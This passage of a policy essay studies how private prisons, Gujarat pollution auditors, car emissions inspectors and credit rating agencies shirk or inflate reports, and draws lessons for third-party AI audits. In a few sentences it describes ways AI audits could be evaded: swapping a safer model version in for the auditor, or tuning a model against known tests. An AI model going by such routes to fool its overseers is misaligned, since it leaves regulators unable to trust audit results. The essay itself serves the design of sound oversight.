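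The allocation of inmates also favoured the private prisons, which held fewer inmates, more of whom psychologists had rated as easy to live with. The private prisons were newer too, about 2 years old on average, against 28 for the public ones. Cabral and colleagues controlled for these differences, but such controls are weak with only 13 prisons. No prison switched between public and private operation during the study, so they could not compare the same prison under both.

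Two prisons in the state of Bahia were a closer match, because they had the same design and 268 places each. Over two years, inmates assaulted one another 3 times in the private prison and 35 times in the public one. Eight prisoners escaped from the public prison and none from the private one, although the private prison had a riot. The largest gap was in legal appointments, with 10,764 in the private prison and 504 in the public one, partly because the company employed its own lawyers while the public prison depended on scarce public attorneys. These differences are large, but they come from only two prisons.

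The evidence suggests that a private prison with a public warden need not be worse than a public prison. There is less evidence that the warden is the reason, because the study had no private prison without a public warden for comparison. Cabral and colleagues support their explanation with interviews, which suggest that wardens usually earn around 40% above their regular pay and that the press and prosecutors watch prisons closely. One warden of a private prison lost the job after outside groups complained of violence against inmates.

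Other countries' experience suggests that supervisors need real power. ESMOR kept officials ignorant even though they were on site. *Can Imprisonment be Cheaper?* (Kantorowicz, 2014) reports that American contracts often require an on-site monitor, but governments rarely provide one because of the cost. In England and Wales, on-site officials control the discipline of inmates, and the government has withheld fees for poor performance. Private prisons in Mississippi may have lengthened sentences through their control of discipline, which official control would prevent. Supervision can also accompany higher costs. In France, public staff guard the prisoners and companies provide services such as food and health care. Kantorowicz reports that these prisons cost 8 to 33% more than comparable public ones, and blames this partly on contracts that cover all of a company's costs and add a profit.

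### Why the comparison is still unsettled

Volokh thinks that most studies of private prisons are too poor to show which sector is better. Two studies of Taft, a privately run federal prison in California, compared its costs with those of the same three public prisons over the same four years. One implied average savings of about 2.8% and the other about 15%. They differed mainly in how they allocated government overhead and whether they adjusted for Taft's larger number of inmates. Findings on quality also differed. One study found fewer assaults at Taft than the public prisons' average, but more drug use and two escapes. Volokh thinks these results make Taft neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The other study found more misconduct than expected given Taft's inmates.

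Inmate selection can bias the results in either direction. Arizona tried not to send seriously ill prisoners to one private prison, which would have made it look cheaper to run. But in Oklahoma, a former case manager admitted that he and his colleagues had transferred troublesome inmates to private prisons to get rid of them.

Volokh also argues that governments have rarely given private prisons a reason to be better. Arizona required private prisons to follow the same daily menus as public ones. A Florida contract for a boys' school specified what the operator had to do, and the operator could have done all of it even if every boy had reoffended on his first day out. If companies must copy public prisons and earn nothing for better results, the modest differences that studies find are unsurprising. This argument weakens the case against private prisons as much as the case for them, because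 no one has properly tested the incentives that either side describes.

Volokh would have governments pay for outcomes, such as less violence or reoffending, instead of for guards hired or courses offered. Taft's contract did this to a small extent, linking 5% of the payment to performance. In a British pilot at Peterborough prison, investors would be paid if reconvictions were at least 7.5% lower than in a matched group, and paid more for larger reductions, up to 13%. Volokh prefers sliding scales like this to a single target, because an operator that is sure to hit or miss a target has no reason to try harder. He expects bonuses and fines to work about equally well, since companies that face fines will bid for a higher basic fee.

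He accepts that operators might neglect whatever the government doesn't measure, or falsify the figures. His remedies include tying only part of the payment to results and giving operators no say in which inmates they receive. These seem reasonable for prisons, where reoffending is common enough to measure. The equivalent for AI audits would be to pay auditors according to whether the model later caused harm that a good auditor would have foreseen, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. The government could instead base payment on what a back-check finds, which it would know much sooner.

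### Supervision and payment in AI audits

A government could copy Brazil by placing an official inside a private audit team and letting that official withhold the fee. The official would need the same access as the auditors and enough skill to recognise a lazy attempt at elicitation. A warden's job is easier in this respect because noticing that a prison has no doctor takes no special training.

Payment by volume may have made private prisons harsher, but it could make auditors more lenient. A prison company paid by the day gains by keeping prisoners longer, and they can't leave. A developer that chooses its own auditor can switch to another, so an auditor paid per audit gains by keeping the developer happy. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them by the day, the danger would be closer to Mississippi's, because auditors would gain by making audits last longer. A third party may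 also choose badly. Hart and colleagues considered letting judges pick the prison for each convict, and worried that companies would cater to judges who wanted harsh or soft treatment.

The greatest difference between prisons and AI audits is how easily people can see that quality has fallen. Inmates know when the food is bad or a guard hits them, and guards know when a shift is understaffed. They can tell lawyers, relatives and journalists, and in Brazil this pressure is supposed to keep wardens honest. When an AI auditor skips a difficult test, there is no immediate harm to alert anyone. The developer's staff may not know, and if they do, their employer may be glad the test was skipped. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to notice, but they could lose their jobs by speaking up. The chance of discovery, μ in the Brazilian model, is therefore probably much lower for audits than for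 prisons. A supervisor's pay and career prospects would then do little to discourage collusion unless the government made discovery more likely, for instance by protecting whistleblowers or ordering random back-checks.

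## Private pollution inspection of factories and cars

Random back-checks have had a serious trial in Gujarat, a state in western India where private auditors measure factory pollution. Pollution is a good test case because emissions can be measured as a number. A second inspector can repeat the reading a few days later, and anyone can compare the two results. Studies of car testing also provide evidence on how private inspectors behave when they compete for customers.

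### Gujarat's auditors under the old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

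The rules looked strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Plants also had reason to fear a bad report. The regulator had ordered water or electricity cut off at least once in the previous year at about a tenth of the plants later studied.

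*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported. The regulator believed the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review.

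### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants they judged to need an audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They picked about half at random and changed the terms of the audit at those plants for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
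- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of measurement and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

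The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They averaged these scores separately for six water measures and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly would score zero. Because scores can be positive or negative, honest errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but habitual underreporting does not.

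Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants still under the old system. These readings did not affect anyone's pay. They let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both arrangements.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. For 73% of plants, auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, which let the plants pass without looking suspiciously clean.

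| | Old system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, from back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some continued, since auditors under the new terms still reported particle levels just below the limit for far more plants than actually had them.

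The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Plants that cleaned up just enough to comply, to save money, could produce such a cluster, but the back-checks found none, so the auditors must have been making up figures. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported, although an auditor who only wanted to please the client would gladly have reported an excellent result. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. The auditors therefore seem to have been both shirking and reporting leniently, since an invented number saved the cost of a test and kept the customer.

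Nine audit firms worked under both arrangements at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new terms than under the old. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. When the researchers also subtracted each plant's back-check reading, the difference within firms was in the same direction but less precise, and could be due to chance.

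### What the plants did

Better reports matter little unless someone acts on them. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants up to one and a half times over. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants the regulator was already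 willing to punish.

The size of the average fall is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of breaking the rules. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

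### Which changes mattered

The researchers applied the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one alone. Their experiment can't show whether random assignment, the central pool or the higher fee would have worked without the others.

Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new terms fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although their timing was not randomised and something else might have changed at the start of 2010.

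The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants, presumably because they realised that checks could now happen there too.

Higher pay alone probably did little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price. On average, auditors therefore earned less from an honest audit under the new terms than they had from an invented one under the old terms. Without back-checks, they could have collected the higher fee and kept inventing measurements.

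Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable to auditors, and back-checks alone would have been a weak deterrent. Random assignment would not have been enough if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements. The trial therefore offers little support for adopting only one of the changes, such as paying auditors from a common fund while the audited company still picks them.

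The results may also be weaker elsewhere. The trial lasted two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors had it run longer. It also used short assignments, which suit a plant that an auditor can measure in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. AI auditors would need these because they might spend months learning how a developer trains and tests its models, but longer assignments would also give the auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

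### Extra visits by government inspectors

The regulator also had its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second trial, run alongside the first, that doubled the rate of government inspection at a random set of plants. The extra visits were also random. Compliance increased only slightly.

The policy was less successful than a count of visits and citations would suggest, because it had less effect on outcomes that mattered more. An earlier draft of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the 2014 working paper estimates that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely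 to reach the extreme polluters that bore most of the penalties.

When inspectors were free to choose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. These plants might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This figure comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It is still striking, because they also find that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

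A contract can easily specify the number of inspections, but much of their value came from public employees' choice of which factories to visit. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny worried about this kind of quality, which is hard to put in a contract. The trial did not compare these employees with private inspectors who had the same freedom, so it can't show that public employees use discretion better. It does suggest that a rule requiring equal testing of every AI model and every risk would waste much of the testers' time.

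Random back-checks are still useful because they have a different purpose. A regulator looking for the worst pollution should send inspectors where it expects to find it. But if it wants auditors to be careful everywhere, it must sometimes check places where the auditors don't expect a check.

### Why competition made car inspectors lenient

Many governments require regular emissions tests for cars and leave them to private garages. The driver chooses the garage and usually wants a pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) reports that, in Hubbard's 1998 study, state officials in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private inspectors did. Such comparisons suggest that private inspectors are more lenient, but other differences between public and private tests can distort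 them.

Most garages that tested cars in New York also sold repairs, which could earn them far more than the tests. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while servicing a car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could bring in over $2,000 a year. Failing a car could put that business at risk. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. A failed car might need immediate repairs, but its owner could take it to another garage for a second opinion.

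Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points, after they adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one fewer failure in every eighty. They estimate that without nearby rivals, garages would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years.

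Garages in busy areas might have passed more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Several further results point to competition instead:

- Some organisations, including city governments and utilities, ran test stations for their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were close by.
- Mechanics could fake a pass by erasing a car's stored fault codes, and the rules made this much easier for cars built before the 2001 model year. Competition raised pass rates for those cars and had almost no effect on newer ones.
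- New garages responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. They could not attract customers with a low introductory price, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year.
- Luxury-car owners were less likely to shop around, and competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.

Bennett and colleagues still caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

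Price controls probably made the problem worse. A garage that can't offer a cheaper test has to attract customers in some other way, and many of them want an easy pass more than anything else. But free prices did not prevent bad audits in Gujarat, where auditors competed by charging too little to cover a proper audit. This suggests that a fixed fee for AI audits would discourage corner-cutting only if the developer could also no longer choose its auditor. Competition can also reward accuracy, however. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

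### Adding a second inspector in Chile

The effect of competition in New York may look small because most garages there already had rivals. Hubbard's estimate for California was also modest. Barahona and colleagues report that the chance of passing rose from 78.4% to 80.2% when a station had at least one competitor in its immediate area. They studied Chile because about half of its local markets outside the capital had only one inspection company.

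Chile's government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each market and awards the contracts by public tender. Between 2015 and 2024, it let new competitors into 13 of the markets studied. Barahona and colleagues followed individual cars through more than 15 million inspections and compared the results at existing stations before and after a competitor arrived. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. The pass rate began to rise about six months before the new company opened, perhaps because the existing one wanted to become known for easy passes.

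The change was largest where one company had previously held a monopoly. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% at nearby monitoring stations, which suggests that the extra passes were not just a correction of earlier strictness. The estimates depend on how the researchers account for gradual changes at each station. Without that adjustment, the effect on pass rates is smaller and less precise.

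Unlike New York's garages, Chilean stations are not allowed to repair cars or sell parts, so they can't have been lenient to win repair work. The inspection fees were apparently enough of an incentive for leniency.

Barahona and colleagues use a simple model to explain why two stations would both cheat even though both would do better if they were both honest. The figures below are my own, invented to fit the model. Suppose the stations share 300 customers and earn $20 on each. If both are honest, each serves 150. If only one is lenient, it attracts 200, while the other 100 choose the honest station because its queue is shorter. A lenient station also faces a penalty if the government catches it, with an expected cost of $4 per customer.

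| | Station A earns | Station B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Only A lenient | $3,200 | $2,000 |
| Both lenient | $2,400 | $2,400 |

Each station earns more by being lenient, whatever the other does, so both end up with $2,400 instead of $3,000. If the expected penalty were above $6.67 per customer, a station would always earn more by being honest. If it were between $5 and $6.67, a station would do best by copying its rival, so both could stay honest or both could stay lenient. A station with no competitor doesn't have this problem, because its customers can't go elsewhere.

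Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each market to a single company, with companies competing for the contract instead of for drivers. Another option is to allow several companies but assign each driver to one of them. Drivers who wanted to switch could pay a tax or trade places with someone else. Assigning AI auditors from a pool would likewise prevent developers from choosing their own auditors.

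However, honest inspections cost no more than careless ones in the model, so it leaves out shirking. A sole AI auditor could still shirk, and the government would have no other auditor to compare it with. Having only one auditor would also remove some benefits of competition. In Chile, inspections became 26% shorter after a competitor arrived, though this might reflect either better service or less careful testing.

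### Cheating in front of the cameras

Mexico City tried to make cheating on emissions tests technically difficult. In 2003 it had 80 licensed test centres, nearly all private. The equipment sent readings directly to a computer, and technicians could not type in a different figure. Every centre had cameras with publicly available video, and officials made unannounced inspections.

Technicians got around this by taking bribes to test a clean "donor" car and enter the dirty car's registration details. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, looked for consecutive tests with nearly identical readings, which are common when the same car is tested twice but rare when the cars are different. By this measure, 63 of the 80 centres were cheating. She estimates that at least 9.6% of owners of older cars paid bribes, which averaged about $20.

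An AI developer could do something similar by giving its auditor a safer version of the model than the one it plans to release. Tamper-proof test records would not expose this unless someone also checked whether the two versions were the same.

Unlike back-checks, Oliva's method can expose cheating without testing any car twice. The cluster of readings just below the limit in Gujarat was a similar warning sign. But these patterns are visible only in large numbers of comparable results. Oliva had records covering 1.6 million vehicles, while a handful of AI developers might produce a few dozen audits a year, each with different tests.

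Stopping the cheating might not have been worth the cost. Oliva simulated a policy that eliminated it and also made repeat tests more expensive. The policy would have prevented deaths valued at about $1.5 million but cost car owners about $3.7 million. Accurate inspection is worth more when a missed problem does more damage, so stopping cheating could be well worth the cost for a dangerous AI model.

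### How many lenient reports must a back-check catch?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lenient report would win an AI auditor a $2 million contract renewal and that exposure would cost it a licence worth $20 million. As with shirking, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure must exceed the gain, so back-checks must catch more than one lenient report in ten.

This is harder than checking one report in ten, because a back-check may not recognise leniency when it sees it. The chance of exposure is the share of reports that someone back-checks, multiplied by the chance that the back-check reveals a lenient report. If exposure always costs the auditor its licence, the regulator needs to check more than the following share:

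| Chance that a back-check reveals leniency | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | Even checking every report is not enough |

Gujarat's 20% back-check rate would therefore deter this auditor only if back-checks caught more than half of the lenient reports they covered. That seems achievable with an emissions meter but much less certain for a judgement about an AI model.

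The regulator must also be willing to revoke auditors' licences. In 2010, New York's officials inspected garages nearly 7,000 times and revoked 66 licences, and drivers still had thousands of garages to choose from. If only five organisations were qualified to audit frontier AI, revoking one licence would remove a fifth of them, so the regulator might hesitate. A regulator that acted on only half of the cases it uncovered would need to uncover twice as many to revoke the same number of licences.

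An auditor with several clients may be harder to deter, because it can lose its licence only once. If it writes five lenient reports before anyone checks them, it stands to gain $10 million, and the chance of catching each report must now be about 13% to deter it. With ten reports, it would gain $20 million, as much as the licence is worth. However, a licence is probably worth more to an auditor with more clients, which would offset some of this effect.

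Severe penalties also do more harm when they are imposed by mistake. Even emissions readings vary from one test to the next. Oliva cites a study in Phoenix in which 8% of cars that passed at the first attempt would have failed an immediate retest. A regulator that revoked a licence after a single conflicting retest would punish some honest inspectors. Gujarat reduced this risk by averaging many readings and by adjusting pay instead of revoking licences. An AI auditor might complete only a few assessments a year, so its regulator would have far fewer results to average.

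The larger difficulty is that a back-check needs a second reading to compare with the first, and only some AI tests can provide one. If an auditor reports that a fixed set of attacks failed 200 times, someone else can run the same attacks on the same version of the model. But if a second auditor invents a new attack that succeeds, the first may simply have been less imaginative. Two honest experts could also disagree about whether a flaw is serious, and neither opinion would prove the other wrong.

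One way around this is to test the auditor on a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a public body could give auditors a model with a hidden flaw. Missing one flaw would prove little, but repeatedly missing flaws that other auditors found would be evidence against the auditor. If an auditor found the flaw but called it minor, that judgment would be easier to assess, because the people who planted the flaw would know how serious it was. The method would work only if the auditor could not tell the planted case from a real one, which would require the developer's help.

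## Credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay a debt. Every rating can eventually be checked against whether the issuer repays or defaults. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a debt already in default. Investors call ratings of BBB– or better "investment grade" and anything lower "speculative" or "junk". Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. The issuer usually chooses and pays the agency. Issuers want high ratings so that they can borrow more cheaply, while investors want accurate ones.

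### From selling books to selling ratings

John Moody began rating American railroad bonds in 1909, in a book he sold to investors. Rating agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) attributes the switch partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors read the ratings without buying the book. An issuer now typically pays 0.04 to 0.05 percent of the amount it borrows, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond.

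By then, government rules had given investors another reason to want ratings. In 1930 the Federal Reserve began using them to judge the risk of the bonds that banks held. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made brokers write down the value of risky securities, using ratings to determine which ones were risky. Rules for money market funds, insurers and banks followed. To keep out worthless ratings, the SEC counted only those from agencies it had recognised, starting with the big three. A newcomer had to be "nationally recognised" to qualify, which was hard to achieve without the SEC's approval. The SEC approved only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

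Rules like these create demand for a rating whether or not it is accurate. Suppose an investment-grade rating lets insurers and pension funds buy a $200 million bond, which lowers its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The issuer saves $200,000 a year, so it would pay $100,000 for the rating even if everyone knew the agency had guessed. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that agencies therefore sell "regulatory licenses" more than information.

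In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Kisgen and Strahan, whose work Jeon and Lovo describe, found that the new status changed the yields on bonds Dominion rated. The effect was strongest around the boundary of investment grade, where most of the rules that depend on ratings apply. Those rules were probably responsible, since investors are unlikely to have suddenly learned that Dominion was good at its job. A law that required frontier developers to obtain an audit would likewise create demand for audits, since a developer would need the certificate even if nobody trusted it.

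### How honest ratings can mislead

An issuer can often find out what rating it would get before it commits to paying for one. This allows "rating shopping", which works as follows:

1. The issuer shows its planned security to several agencies.
2. Each agency privately tells the issuer what rating it would give.
3. The issuer pays for the most favourable rating and has it published.
4. Investors see that rating and never learn about the others.

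Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that when issuers choose which ratings to publish, the published ratings are too favourable even if every agency is honest. The problem is worse for complex securities, because honest agencies disagree about them more. In an invented example, a security has a 1% chance of default. Each agency is equally likely to estimate 0.9% or 1.1% if the security is simple, and 0.5% or 1.5% if it is complex. The issuer publishes only the lowest estimate it receives.

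| Agencies consulted | Average published estimate, simple security | Average published estimate, complex security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.95% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.93% | 0.63% |

An investor who knew how many agencies the issuer had consulted could correct for this. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, assume that some investors do but that others take ratings at face value, perhaps including pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on investment performance. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a favourable rating. Under a broad range of assumptions, the model's market works better with one agency than with two. Competition can therefore mislead the public even without the leniency it produced among vehicle inspectors.

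Issuers of complex securities could also design them to get the ratings they wanted. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that issuers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. An AI developer with a copy of its auditor's tests could similarly adjust its model until it passed.

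### When reputation keeps an agency honest

The agencies' usual defence is that no single fee is worth their reputation. Bolton and colleagues work out when this is true. Suppose an agency privately believes that a security is bad. The issuer will pay for a good rating but not for a bad one. If the agency gives a good rating and the security defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency will be honest only if

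F < q × V,

where F is the fee for the good rating, q is the chance that investors catch the agency, and V is the present value of the future profits it would then lose. In the model, q is the chance that the agency's private doubts are right, multiplied by the chance that a bad security defaults.

Suppose an agency earns $2 million a year, which is worth $20 million today at a discount rate of 10%. An issuer offers it $500,000 for an undeserved rating. The first row shows an honest agency, and each other row changes one thing.

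| | F | q | V | q × V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.5m | 5% | $20m | $1.0m | Honest |
| A boom makes defaults rarer | $0.5m | 2% | $20m | $0.4m | Inflates |
| A rival cuts future profits to $0.8m a year | $0.5m | 5% | $8m | $0.4m | Inflates |
| A complex product brings a larger fee | $1.5m | 5% | $20m | $1.0m | Inflates |

In the last row, the large fee is a one-off. If the agency expected such fees to continue, V would rise too, and the agency might stay honest. A temporary boom in a lucrative product is therefore especially dangerous, because it raises the agency's immediate gain from dishonesty without a matching rise in V.

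Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model how a rating agency's reputation develops over time. They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors give more weight to a trusted agency's ratings, so issuers will pay more for good ones.

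Cole and Cooley are less pessimistic. In *Rating Agencies*, they present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound, and they blame regulators' reliance on ratings instead. The two views are partly compatible. An agency whose customers need its ratings for legal reasons will keep many of those customers after it loses its reputation, which makes V smaller. The big three remained powerful after 2008, despite the worst failure in their history.

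### What happened when issuers began to pay

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

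The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern, and comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out a general improvement in the bonds themselves.

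However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. There is evidence that agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid rivals, after they began charging issuers. This may be because issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. AI auditors may face a similar trade-off, because a developer will probably tell more to an auditor it chose.

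Investors can be biased customers too. Someone who owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and someone betting against it wants the rating to fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited their client's position, though the bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the reason to inflate ratings does not give an agency a reason to make them accurate. He points to S&P ratings that stayed inflated even where the agency had nothing to gain from pleasing issuers.

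### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was a minor agency until the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition.

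Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one notch higher, such as A instead of A–, for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, and to about one in seventeen for individual bonds. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

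Ratings also became worse at separating risky firms from safe ones, which is much more worrying than the small rise in average ratings. In one comparison of S&P's ratings, when Fitch's share was low, speculative-grade firms had 7.7 times the three-year default risk of investment-grade firms. When Fitch's share was high, they had only 2.2 times the risk.

Shopping can't easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in America whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer therefore couldn't avoid a bad rating from either agency by refusing to pay. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting, as in the third row of the example.

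Fitch may have happened to grow in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons, which is harder to rule out. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Where Fitch was strong, firms' accounts also predicted default as well as they had before, so default had not become harder to foresee. But the result is still disputed, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it with this problem in mind. Competition had the opposite effect in another market. When S&P began rating insurance companies, which only A.M. Best had rated before, it used stricter standards than A.M. Best.

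### AAA ratings for mortgage securities

The best-known failure involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank pools many debts, often mortgages or securities made from mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first and the highest last, so the highest can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. Its safety depends on how likely the debts are to default together. About 60% of all structured products, the broader category that includes CDOs, had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

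Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency used a model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, and its staff could then adjust the result. They raised it in 84% of cases. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the share rated AAA. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model was least favourable, the model calculated an AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA.

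The experience of the CDO's manager and protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. This suggests that analysts were not correcting for something the model had missed. The agency also departed from its own standards. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of AAA-rated CDOs met its published default-risk limit for that grade. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

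A contract could have specified the rating model, but the adjustments required judgement, as does an AI auditor's decision about whether a flaw is serious. Those adjustments nearly always favoured the issuer.

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake. S&P's president told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse in housing. Some evidence supports this defence. Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it would have broken down if they had fallen by 2%. The SEC also found little direct evidence of misconduct in more than two million emails, apart from a few embarrassing ones.

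But a mistake about house prices doesn't explain why staff so often overrode the model in the same direction. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) also compared two departments of a single agency. The ratings division, which dealt with new business, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored CDOs after their sale. CDOs that the ratings division had treated more favourably were more likely to be downgraded. Since both departments had the same employer, their incentives are a more likely explanation for the difference than what anybody could have known about housing.

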